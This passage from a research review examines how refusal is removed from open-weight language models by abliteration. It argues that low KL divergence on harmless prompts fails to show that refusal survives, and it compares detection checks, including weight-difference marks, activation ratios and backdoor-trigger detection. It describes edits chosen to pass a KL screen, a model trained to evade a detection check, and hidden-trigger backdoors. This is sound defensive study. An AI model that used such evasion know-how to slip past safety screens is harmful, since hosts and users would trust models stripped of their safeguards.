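An experiment by Felicio shows how much this matters even for ordinary ability. Two methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, produced versions of Gemma-3 4B with the same divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One version lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Felicio measured the divergence on replies to the same kind of problem that the benchmark tests, so unrepresentative prompts can't explain the gap. Felicio ran both models on text from the original model, as in teacher forcing, and notes that such statistics don't measure how changes compound when a model writes freely.

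### When the edit was chosen for low divergence

The points above would apply even if KL divergence had played no part in choosing the edit. The best-known methods for removing refusal choose the edit partly for its low divergence on harmless prompts, which makes a low value even less informative.

Each edit in Young's 2026 study came from a search over 100 settings, which selected the one with the fewest refusals among those that met the 0.1 divergence limit. As with the 2024 edits, a screen that used the search's own prompts and limit would almost certainly pass the selected edit.

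How much a pass should reassure the host depends on how often different kinds of model pass. For example, 1,000 altered models might include 900 that are only quantised and 100 that have lost their refusal through an edit chosen for low KL. If half of the quantised models and all of the edited ones pass the screen, 550 models pass, and 18% of those lack refusal, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. In this case, a pass should make the host more worried.

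The assumption about quantised models is invented but plausible. When Felicio rounded weights to four bits, the median divergence was 0.108 nats and some copies reached 0.75. Those are averages over all positions, so the share that would pass a first-token screen could be quite different. If every quantised model passed, the share without refusal would stay at 10%, and the host would have learned nothing from the screen. A pass is reassuring only if models without refusal fail more often than the others, and selection for low KL prevents that.

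A screen would still catch some cruder edits. Young's earlier search set no hard limit on KL and produced two models with values above 1.6, which would easily fail the screen. More careful edits would pass, so the screen tests how carefully someone made the edit.

Selection can also make the reported value too low. Suppose a setting's true average on harmless requests is 0.11 nats and the average on a random set of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.01. The measured value then has about a 16% chance of falling below 0.10. A search that tries many settings is more likely to include one whose measured value is well below its true average, although the errors will be correlated because every setting is tested on the same prompts. The risk is greatest when the limit excludes settings that remove more refusal, since the search will then tend to select a setting just under the limit.

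Young points out that abliteration tools are usually evaluated with the same easily computed signals they optimise. The 2026 study therefore adds measurements that the search doesn't use, including refusal rates on 972 held-out harmful prompts and teacher-forced divergence on benign ones. Measuring divergence on new harmless prompts shows whether it stays low outside the search's own test set, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

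### What a small value can support

None of these papers treats benign divergence as a complete safety test. Dutta and colleagues study how users experience compressed models, *CANS* calls stable outputs a proxy for capability, and Young measures refusal separately. Gao and colleagues define their test for a stated set of prompts and make no claim about others. It would be a mistake to use a divergence figure from them as evidence about safety.

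Low divergence on harmless prompts seems useful as one safety signal among several when any loss of refusal would be accidental, as with a faulty file conversion or ordinary quantisation. Such changes are unlikely to remove refusal while leaving everyday replies untouched. But an edit can be designed to do that, and a host who doesn't know how a model was altered can't use the KL value to tell whether the change was accidental or designed.

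A small average divergence is evidence that, on prompts like the ones tested, the edited model's first-token probabilities are on average close to the original's. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in any event's probability to 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats, 16 at 0.05 and 22 at 0.1. Gross damage, such as opening most replies with nonsense, is therefore unlikely. A small teacher-forced divergence extends the comparison to later tokens, although gains and losses can cancel. If the prompts were not used to choose the edit, the result should also hold for other ordinary requests of the same kind.

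The same measurement would support a much stronger conclusion if it were made on harmful requests that the original model refuses. If the divergence were at most 0.01 nats on each request, the probability of opening with a refusal could not have fallen by more than 7 percentage points on any of them.

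## What changes while divergence on harmless prompts stays small

The most direct evidence comes from Young's 2026 study. All 42 of its main edits met the limit of 0.1 nats on first-token KL when Young selected them. Some of the edited models refused almost no harmful requests, while one refused as many as before. Most kept their benchmark scores, but two further edits within the same limit removed much of the model's ability to write programs. Arditi and colleagues had earlier measured a small but consistent drop on a test of truthfulness.

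### Forty-two edits under one limit

Young edited ten chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models form five pairs, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Two pairs are from Qwen, and Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small supply one each. Young applied four edits to every model. Three are direction-based and remove one or a few directions. The fourth is optimisation-based and uses no refusal direction. It adjusts each targeted weight matrix until the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, with a penalty for disturbing the harmless outputs. The two smallest models also received another direction-based edit.

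This makes 42 edited models, which Young tested on 972 held-out harmful prompts. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets, and the other 200 are requests for malicious code from a collection Young helped compile. Each model wrote one reply per prompt, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens, with any separate reasoning stage switched off. WildGuard then labelled the replies.

Young did not preregister the study, chose each edit of the larger models from a single search, and added several analyses after seeing the results. No one checked WildGuard's labels by hand. These weaknesses could explain small differences between models, but not the large spread in refusal among models with similar KL values.

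### How much refusal remained

The table gives the lowest and highest values among the edits of each model.

| Model | Refusal before editing | Refusal after editing | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 3.9% to 47.4% | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 14.0% to 74.3% | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 26.6% to 73.8% | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 0.6% to 90.1% | 0.05 to 0.09 |
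| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 3.6% to 33.5% | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 10.8% to 68.3% | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% to 32.8% | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% to 28.5% | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 4.7% to 52.6% | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 18.0% to 73.8% | 0.02 to 0.06 |

Both extremes, 0.6% and 90.1%, come from edits of Gemma 4 31B. The direction-based edits alone range from 3.6% to 90.1%.

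First-token KL did not predict where in this range a model would fall. Two edits of Qwen2.5 7B both had a KL of about 0.02, but one edited model refused 4.7% of the harmful prompts and the other refused 52.6%. Across all 42 edits, the rank correlation between KL and remaining refusal, calculated from the values Young reports, is about 0.05.

When the edited models stopped refusing, they mostly gave harmful answers instead. HarmBench's classifier labeled 23.3% of the original Qwen2.5 7B's replies harmful, compared with 79.0% for the edited version that refused 4.7% of the harmful prompts. That edit's KL divergence on harmless prompts was a fifth of the limit. Among the larger edited models, the same classifier labeled 75.1% of non-refusals harmful, while WildGuard's separate label for harmful content gave 55.8%. These figures could be too low, because many replies reached the 512-token limit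 and their most harmful parts might have come after it.

The edits also changed how models responded to harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Young tested 350 requests from two sets designed to catch models that refuse too readily. Refusals fell significantly for 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the Gemma 4 model that still refused 90.1% of harmful prompts. Most users would welcome this change, but the low KL on ordinary instructions did not indicate that it had happened.

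### Why the limit does not settle how much refusal is left

The searches usually removed more refusal when the KL limit allowed larger changes to harmless outputs. Young repeated the selection at stricter and looser limits and counted refusals on the 100 harmful prompts that the searches used. Averaged over the 42 combinations, about 57 refusals remained at a limit of 0.05, 43 at 0.1 and 33 at 0.2, compared with 93 to 100 for the original models. These are counts of stock phrases on the searches' own prompts, so they are not comparable with the held-out rates in the table.

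Even so, the correlation among the finished models is only 0.05, because the trade-off differs between combinations of model and edit. Some lose nearly all refusal at a KL of 0.02, while others lose very little at 0.09. Someone who runs the search can see the trade-off, but a host who has only the finished model and its KL can't tell which kind of case it is.

The failed edit of Gemma 4 31B is the extreme case. Of the 100 settings tried in the search, ten met the KL limit. At all 28 settings with a KL below 3 nats, the model still refused at least 98 of 100 prompts. Refusal fell only above 3 nats, thirty times the limit, where the edited model has little in common with the original. The selected edit had a KL of 0.093 on harmless prompts, just under the limit, yet the model refused slightly more held-out prompts than the original did. A screen that used higher KL as a sign of lost refusal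 would have ranked this model among the most suspicious of the 42.

The cause of the failure is unknown. Researchers who saw similar failures on Gemma 3 blamed a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate a difference-in-means vector, but Young did not measure Gemma 4's activations. The failure doesn't show that the model is robust, since another edit left it refusing only 0.6% of the prompts.

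Part of the variation between models comes from their architecture. The argument that weight orthogonalisation has the same effect as directional ablation assumes that a module's output goes straight into the residual stream. The Gemma and OLMo models in this study first normalise the output and multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Suppose that $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and that an edited matrix outputs $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. If the gains are 1 and 2, the model adds $(-0.8, 1.2)$ to the stream, leaving aside the normalisation, which only changes the length. The component along $\hat r$ is now

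$$0.6 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.48,$$

so part of the direction that the edit removed has come back.

To find out how much this matters, Young made four control edits that allow for the gains, one for each Gemma and OLMo model. Each model refused less often than with the uncorrected edit, by 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points. On Gemma 4 31B, the refusal rate was 40.4% with the uncorrected edit and 20.5% with the corrected one. The corrected edit also had a slightly lower first-token KL, 0.061 instead of 0.069, so the model appeared closer to the original despite refusing much less.

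Chance also affects refusal rates. Young repeated all ten searches on the two smallest models with a different random seed but the same method, prompts and KL limit, although three of the repeats also used smaller prompt batches. Held-out refusal changed significantly every time, with a median change of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Two people who followed the same recipe and reported KL values under the same limit could therefore publish models with quite different refusal rates.

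A determined editor could leave less refusal than the rates in the table. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than the study's best edit of the same original. One of the four refused 0.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit. The four models had higher teacher-forced divergences, at 0.085 to 0.151 nats per token compared with 0.042 to 0.060, but their average benchmark scores stayed within one point of the original's. These models did not have to meet the 0.1 limit on first-token KL.

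Finally, the KL values are less exact than they look. When Young measured 46 of the finished models again, four were just above the limit, at 0.103 to 0.107. One was the Gemma 4 model that refused 0.6% of prompts. A strict screen might have rejected it, though the excess was too small to suggest that anything important had changed. Software caused a bigger discrepancy. The edited Gemma 2 files loaded by default with an attention method that skips a step that the original model uses, and their KL values were 0.40 to 0.49. When both models used the same method, the same weights gave 0.07 to 0.11. A host who didn't know about the mismatch would have attributed the whole difference to the edit.

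### Newer models and different kinds of harmful request

The study mainly aimed to find out whether refusal has become harder to remove. The developer of the optimisation-based method claims that direction-based edits increasingly fail on new models. If that were generally true, a host could assume that recent models keep much of their refusal under a KL limit.

The results don't support such a rule. After direction-based edits, the newer model of each pair refused more than the older one by an average of 36.9 points for OLMo, 17.3 for the small Qwen pair, 10.7 for the large Qwen pair and 4.7 for Gemma. The newer Mistral Small refused 1.2 points less. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model already refused 13 to 16 points more before editing, which accounts for most or all of the difference afterwards. Only the OLMo difference exceeded run-to-run variation under both of Young's estimates of that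 variation. After the optimisation-based edit, the differences ranged from 26.0 points less refusal in the newer model (Gemma) to 34.4 points more (large Qwen pair), but each edited model came from only one search.

For OLMo, Young points to Labunets's theory that training on refusals with varied opening words makes ablating a single direction less effective. Labunets tested this on a small OLMo 2 model, so it is a plausible explanation, but nobody has checked whether it applies to these two releases.

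The Gemma result depends on the set of harmful prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused 6.8 points less than the older one on the four public test sets, but 49.3 points more on the malicious-code requests. Refusal generally disappeared most completely on the code requests, where 15 of the 32 edited versions of the larger models refused none of the 200. An overall refusal rate can therefore hide a complete loss of refusal on one subject, much as an average KL can hide a large change on a few prompts.

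### Ability

Young used five benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count), and HumanEval and MBPP, which both ask for short programs. For 32 of the 42 edits, the average score changed by less than one point in either direction, which could easily be chance. The other ten lost between 1.1 and 4.2 points, and seven of those are edits of Gemma 4 31B or OLMo 2 32B. The edit with the largest average loss was of OLMo 2 and had a KL of 0.049, half the limit. Most of its loss came from MBPP, where the score fell from 44.0% to 30.8%.

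Two of the four control edits lowered benchmark scores much more. The OLMo 2 32B edit, with a KL of 0.085, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, with drops of 19.2 on MBPP and 13.4 on HumanEval. The Gemma 4 31B edit lowered them by 21.4 points on average, though its KL of 0.061 was lower than that of 26 of the 42 main edits. HumanEval fell from 92.7% to 39.7%, MBPP from 71.4% to 37.8%, and MMLU-Pro and IFEval by about ten points each. The average implies that GSM8K, which fell most in earlier comparisons of edits, changed by less than a point.

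First-token KL may have failed to detect this damage because a model can begin its reply to a programming request normally and then write a program that fails. The KL measurement also used 100 general instructions as prompts, which test programming only lightly, if at all.

The study's correlations show the same pattern. Across 56 edited models (the 42 main edits, the four controls and the ten repeats), first-token KL had a rank correlation of −0.03 with average benchmark change (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24). Teacher-forced divergence on the 350 harmless requests had a rank correlation of −0.48 with that change (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24), so models whose longer replies had changed more also tended to lose more ability.

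This comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token KL. Young kept only edits with a KL below 0.1, so the main edits range from 0.018 to just under 0.1, less than sixfold. Teacher-forced divergence had no such limit and ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token, about seventyfold. As with the 2024 edits, the narrow range of KL makes any relationship hard to detect, and most of the benchmark changes are small enough to be largely noise. Without the limit, a very high KL would probably go with serious damage more often than these figures suggest. The result is still relevant to screening, because only models below the limit remain after a screen, and among those a KL of 0.03 is no better a sign of preserved ability than a KL of 0.09.

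The four main edits of Gemma 4 31B show how loosely the measures go together even for a single original.

| Edit of Gemma 4 31B | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence | Refusal | Average benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.055 | 0.026 | 67.8% | −2.8 |
| B | 0.069 | 0.007 | 40.4% | −0.5 |
| C | 0.085 | 0.279 | 0.6% | −2.2 |
| D | 0.093 | 0.042 | 90.1% | −1.2 |

Edits B and C have similar first-token KLs, but their teacher-forced divergences differ by a factor of 40. The original model gave the tokens of its own replies an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.90. Edit B lowered that to 0.89 and edit C to 0.68. Edit D removed no refusal but lowered the model's benchmark scores by about a point.

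Teacher-forced divergence also correlates with remaining refusal, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 across the 42 main edits. The choice of prompts may explain part of this. The original models refuse some of the 350 harmless but alarming requests, and the teacher-forced measure then scores the edited model on the text of a refusal. An edited model that no longer refuses gives that text a low probability, which raises its divergence. Divergence is still a poor predictor of how much refusal remains in any one model. An edit of Mistral Small 2409 had a divergence of 0.018 and left 6.9% refusal, while an edit of Gemma 2 had a divergence of 0.068 and left 73.8%.

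### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which none of these five benchmarks does. Each of its 817 questions has a false answer based on a common misconception. One asks what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Arditi and colleagues (2024) used a multiple-choice version, in which a model's score is the share of probability, among the listed answers, that it gives to the true ones.

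TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which all 13 edited models did worse. Qwen 72B, for example, lost 1.4 points and Yi 34B lost 3.5. For a single model, a loss of one or two points would mean little, because the standard error of a score based on 817 questions can be as high as 1.75 points. But chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop in every model. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, since related models answered the same questions, but no other benchmark in the study showed such a consistent change.

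As with other abilities, first-token KL did not track the size of the loss. Llama-3 70B had the second-lowest KL of the 13 models, 0.021, and its score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. Gemma 7B's KL was more than four times as high, but its score fell by almost the same amount, from 47.1% to 44.7%.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the questions are close to the kind a model refuses, because their categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Answering such a question well often means rejecting what it assumes. If refusing a request and rejecting an assumption partly depend on the same direction, removing it would weaken both. That would also explain why scores on general knowledge tests such as MMLU hardly changed.

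The loss might instead come from other things in the difference-in-means vector, in which case a better choice of direction would avoid it. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar loss with difference-in-means directions, and the directions they trained for low side effects reduced it by about 40%. So at least part of the loss seems avoidable. The rest could come from removing refusal itself or from other things that the trained directions still contain.

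An unreviewed blog post from July 2026 reports a larger effect when models write their own answers. The evidence is weak, because the author edited each model only once and a discussion site's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against machine-written text. On 790 TruthfulQA questions, the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% for a 27B Qwen model whose KL on harmless prompts was 0.034. The share rose from 42.2% to 47.7% for an 8B Llama model and did not rise for a 9B Gemma model. The author did not measure KL on the TruthfulQA questions. It could be small there too, since a model's preferred answer can flip at a divergence of 0.02 nats.

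Dispositions other than truthfulness may also shift. Young cites a 2026 preprint by Aleksander Fafuła, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had not provoked any refusals before the edit.

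## Which checks notice the edit

### Counting refusals

Counting refusals requires the least access of any check because it uses only the text of the replies. It also measures refusal directly, so it works for any editing method if the requests, settings and scorer are suitable.

The requests should be ones the original model refuses, because a request it already answers can't show a loss of refusal. Young's 2026 study therefore also reports the share of originally refused requests that each edited model still refuses.

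Totals can hide changes that cancel out. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an unreviewed comparison by the developer of a toolkit for inspecting edited models, tested 12 altered versions of one Google model on 400 HarmBench requests. One version had a small fine-tuned add-on meant to allow cybersecurity requests and little else. It complied with 95 requests, compared with 84 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. But compliance with cybercrime requests rose from 7 to 24 out of 67, while compliance with copyright requests fell from 56 to 38 out of 100.

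Both models also need to be tested with the same settings. Measured by phrase matching, the original Gemma model complied with 18.8% of the requests in its default mode and 33.5% with reasoning explicitly switched on. Someone who tested the two models in different modes could mistake that gap for an effect of the edit. Small differences can appear even between identical models. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a similar comparison of 23 versions of a smaller model, included two releases with identical weights that complied with 394 and 397 of the 400 requests.

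The choice of scorer matters more. In Young's study, the average refusal rate of the 42 edited models was only 0.5 points higher when measured by phrase matching on the first 100 tokens of each reply than when measured by WildGuard. For individual models, however, the two scorers differed by 7.0 points on average. Phrase matching found significantly more refusals than WildGuard in 14 models and significantly fewer in 11, so subtracting a constant from its results would not correct the disagreement.

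The two scorers also agreed less often on individual replies after editing. Cohen's κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies that both scorers label the same way, and $p_e$ is the share they would label the same way if their labels were independent. With phrase matching applied to the whole reply, κ was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the 32 edited models in the main study, which leaves out the two smallest originals. In raw terms, agreement fell from about 92% of replies to 72%.

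Long replies cause much of the disagreement between phrase matching and WildGuard. An edited model may answer a request and add a warning hundreds of tokens later, and a phrase list counts that reply as a refusal. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate 17.7 points higher than WildGuard's among replies that reached the 512-token limit, but 1.2 points lower among replies that ended sooner.

Young cites earlier work in which agreement with human labels (κ) was 0.37 for phrase matching and 0.61 for WildGuard. That favours WildGuard, but it can still make many errors at 0.61, and edited models may produce replies that are harder to classify. Either scorer would clearly show a fall in refusal from 90% to 5%, but to judge a difference of seven points, a tester would need to read the replies on which the scorers disagree.

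A refusal count covers only the requests in the test set. Messenger (2026) warns in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that someone could train a model to refuse well-known test prompts and still comply with new ones.

### Divergence in separate groups

A tester who can see token probabilities can also calculate divergence on the prompts the original model refuses. This can detect changes that refusal counts miss. Suppose a model can only open with "refuse" or "comply", and an edit lowers the probability of "refuse" from 99.75% to 60%. Under greedy decoding both models still refuse, so the refusal count stays the same, but the first-token KL is about 0.49 nats.

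These prompts need a separate average, because a mixed average can hide large changes on them. Harmless requests that sound dangerous also need one, since nearly all of Young's edits reduced refusals of those too.

Within each group, the mean can still mislead. For all 12 altered versions of Gemma 4 12B, the mean first-token KL on 100 harmless prompts was between 4 and 20 times the median. One version had a mean of 0.064 nats and a median of 0.004. The 50 prompts with the lowest values contributed at most about 3% of its total divergence, so nearly all of it came from the other 50, perhaps from just a few of them. If the tester also reports the median and the largest values, readers can tell a slight change everywhere from a large change on a few requests. The prompts with the largest values are also worth reading, because they may be requests that the original model was close to refusing.

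Published KL values are hard to compare unless the prompts and the calculation match. Abliterlitics remeasured KL for ten releases of the smaller Gemma model whose makers had published a figure. One measured value was 89 times the published one, and the other nine were lower by factors of 2.8 to 33. The developer attributes most of the gaps to a different set of harmless prompts.

A large divergence on refused prompts doesn't prove that refusal has gone. Suppose the original model opens 99% of its refusals with "I" and 1% with "Sorry", while the edited model does the reverse. The first-token KL is about 4.5 nats, although both models refuse every time. A tester can therefore use divergence on refused prompts to detect a change, but has to read or classify the replies to find out what changed.

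### Marks in the weights

Anyone who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without running either model or choosing any prompts. Pure weight orthogonalisation leaves a distinctive mark. Since $W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$ and $\hat r^\top \hat r = 1$,

$$W - W' = \hat r\,(\hat r^\top W),$$

$$\hat r^\top W' = \hat r^\top W - (\hat r^\top \hat r)\,\hat r^\top W = 0.$$

A tester who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones and will find that each edited matrix differs by a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of $\hat r$. If the original isn't available, the tester can look for a direction that none of the edited matrices can write to.

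The tester doesn't need to know $\hat r$ in advance. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give their sizes. The difference left by pure orthogonalisation has only one piece, whose column direction is $\hat r$. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures how close an edit comes to this pattern with

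$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

averaged over matrices in the middle layers. $E_1$ is 1 for a rank-one difference and 0.1 for a difference spread equally over ten pieces. Without the original, the tester can decompose each $W'$ instead and look for a singular value of zero, apart from rounding, that belongs to the same direction in every edited matrix. Unedited matrices are unlikely to share such a direction by chance, but the tester would still have to show that it controls refusal.

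Other edits need not leave these marks. Young's searches, for example, also tune the strength of the edit. If an edit removes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the component, then

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^\top W, \qquad \hat r^\top W' = (1-\alpha)\,\hat r^\top W.$$

The difference from the original still has rank one, but the edited matrices can write to $\hat r$, so searching them without the original finds nothing. Removing several directions raises the rank of the difference, and rescaling the matrix's rows to their original lengths afterwards can also raise it. The optimisation-based edit in Young's study allows a rank of up to 50.

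Public edits vary just as much. Abliterlitics found that in five of ten full edits of Gemma 4 12B, a single piece made up at least 96% of the squared size of the average difference. The share was 94% in another edit and between 19% and 79% in the other four. Two further releases began as rank-two add-ons, but the changes were so small that storing the merged weights at 16-bit precision rounded most of them away. The remaining difference was mostly rounding error, spread over many directions.

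The size of an edit was a poor guide to how much refusal it removed. One release changed 12 of the model's 666 weight tensors (the arrays that hold its parameters), and compliance rose from 21.0% to 89.8%. Another changed 620 tensors, and compliance rose to 67.0%. Across the ten edits, the rank correlation between the number of changed tensors and compliance is about −0.3, which could be chance with so few edits. The rank correlation between first-token KL and compliance is about −0.05.

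The contrast is clearer in the smaller Gemma model. One release changed 381 of the model's 719 tensors but complied with 123 of 400 requests, the same number as the original. A second changed the same 381 tensors by 7.5 times as much on average and complied with 288. A third changed 21 tensors and complied with 375. First-token KL on harmless prompts was 0.0017 nats for the release that kept its refusal and 0.0021 for the one with 21 changed tensors. Both comparisons come from unreviewed practitioner work in which a language model judged the replies, but judging errors could hardly account for the difference between 123 and 375.

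A clear rank-one mark shows that someone made a concentrated edit to the weights, but not what the edit was for. In one control experiment, Hurtado restored refusal in an abliterated model, which raised its refusal rate from 12% to 100%, and $E_1$ was still 1.0. In another, Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The model kept refusing, and $E_1$ was again 1.0. The tester has to run the model to find out whether the edit weakened refusal, strengthened it or did something else.

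### Comparing activations

Activations can show whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Messenger's method runs a model on 16 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. It measures how far apart the two groups' activations lie along their difference-in-means direction, in standard deviations. Models with intact safety training should show a large separation, so this version of the check doesn't need the original model for comparison.

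Messenger tested 14 models with mixed results. In Llama-3.1 8B, abliteration reduced the separation from 5.67 to 3.33, just below the 3.5 needed to pass. In Gemma-2 9B, it fell only from 4.66 to 4.54, although the edited model complied with all 20 harmful test requests and the original with about one. Messenger then compared the edited Gemma's direction with the original's. Their cosine similarity was as low as 0.70 in some layers, which Messenger counts as a detection. But the average across layers was 0.84, above the method's own limit of 0.8, so the result depends on whether the limit applies to individual layers or to the average.

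An uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1 8B complied with nearly every request but kept both the separation and the direction, so neither version of the check detected it. The measurements are also noisy. With only 16 pairs, the typical 95% confidence interval for a separation was 3.4 standard deviations wide, nearly as large as the passing score.

Hurtado's check combines activations with weights and always uses the original. It runs both models on 500 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and takes each activation's component along the original's refusal direction. The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts, over the middle layers, gives the ratio

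$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the edited model}}{\text{gap in the original}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the two kinds of prompt are as far apart along that direction as before, and a ratio near 0 means they no longer differ along it. Hurtado puts $\rho$ and $E_1$ on a common scale and combines them, so that a low $\rho$ and a high $E_1$ both increase suspicion of a model.

Hurtado tested this score on 57 public models that had lost refusal and 37 ordinary fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen model without refusal gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.84 for $\rho$ alone, 0.90 for $E_1$ alone and 0.95 for the combination. Combining the two measures helps because they make different mistakes. $\rho$ can miss an edit that removes several directions, and it gives only a weak signal for models that decide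 during their written reasoning whether to refuse. $E_1$ catches many of these edits but also flags some harmless ones, especially merges of several models.

With the threshold set on other model families, the combined check detected 90% of the models without refusal and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Hurtado ran Messenger's comparison with an original on nearly the same models, and it detected 42% and wrongly flagged 20%.

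At Hurtado's rates, if 10% of uploaded models lacked refusal, about 48% of flagged models would lack it, compared with about 1% of those that passed. This check is far more useful than a harmless-prompt KL screen, where a pass could even make missing refusal more likely. The rates are probably optimistic, because the ordinary models included none with strengthened refusal, which $E_1$ would tend to flag, and because Hurtado left out 14 models that still refused even though their makers presented them as edited.

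The check also needs the true original model as its reference. If a host accepts an already edited model instead, the reference and the model being checked look alike, and the check finds little. The reference should come from the original developer, in a form the host can verify. Hurtado also trained a small model to pass the check. That model passed while giving unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts, so a pass is weak evidence of safety when the person who modified the model knows how the check works.

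### When nobody knows the trigger

Refusal counts, divergence on refused prompts and both activation checks work because testers know that refusal matters and know which requests elicit it. If someone instead trained a model to write insecure code whenever an unusual phrase appears in the request, no existing prompt set would be likely to contain that phrase. The trained model and the original could give the same answers to every request a tester thinks of, and separating the prompts into groups wouldn't help. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations test only for what their designers had in mind.

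Comparing weights is more promising here, because the training must have changed some of them even if the trigger never appears in a test. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a running model's activity along the main directions of the weight difference and flags inputs that produce unusual activity. In one test, the method detected the hidden trigger in all five backdoored models. With the altered weights alone, detection was still perfect for two of the five but no better than chance for another.

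*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself. It ranks tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them and looks for the trigger at the top. The raw ranking was useless because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method recovered triggers only after the researchers compared each token's score with its scores in a group of harmless fine-tunes.

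Much of model diffing, the search for differences between two models, uses activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on the finding that training on a narrow task shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. The method averages the difference between the two models' activations over ordinary text, then translates that average into tokens or adds an amplified version back to see what the model writes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) instead learn a shared dictionary of directions from both models and look for those that changed. They tested ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with a planted change such as a false fact or a forbidden word, and report that the method reliably isolated directions that caused the new behaviour.

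Ordinary outputs may also contain a usable signal that is hard to see in the average KL. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' logits on text unrelated to the changed behaviour and lists the tokens that most often appear among the largest changes. Judging by the toy model, this might work for refusal ablation. The edit lowered the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt from −5 to −6, a large shift, but the KL was only 0.0025 nats. If the words that open refusals became similarly less likely across thousands of ordinary prompts, they would stand out in the list. This is still a conjecture, because *Diff Mining* concerns fine-tuned models.

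The main objection to these methods is that someone still has to interpret the changes they detect. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights and activations, and Barez and colleagues describe how hard it is to establish which of a fine-tuned model's features came from the fine-tuning. The comparison tool can also create apparent differences of its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. A difference between shared and model-specific features appeared when a dictionary with 1,024 directions was used to represent 700 features, and disappeared when one with 4,096 directions was used to represent 450.

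Internal comparisons don't always find more than a careful reading of outputs. Kempf and colleagues had a language model describe differences between two models' replies, and it did about as well as a method based on internal features. But describing output differences requires prompts on which the replies differ, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger lacks those prompts. An internal comparison can suggest where to look, but the tester then has to guess what the change does, write prompts that might bring it out, and compare the two models' replies.
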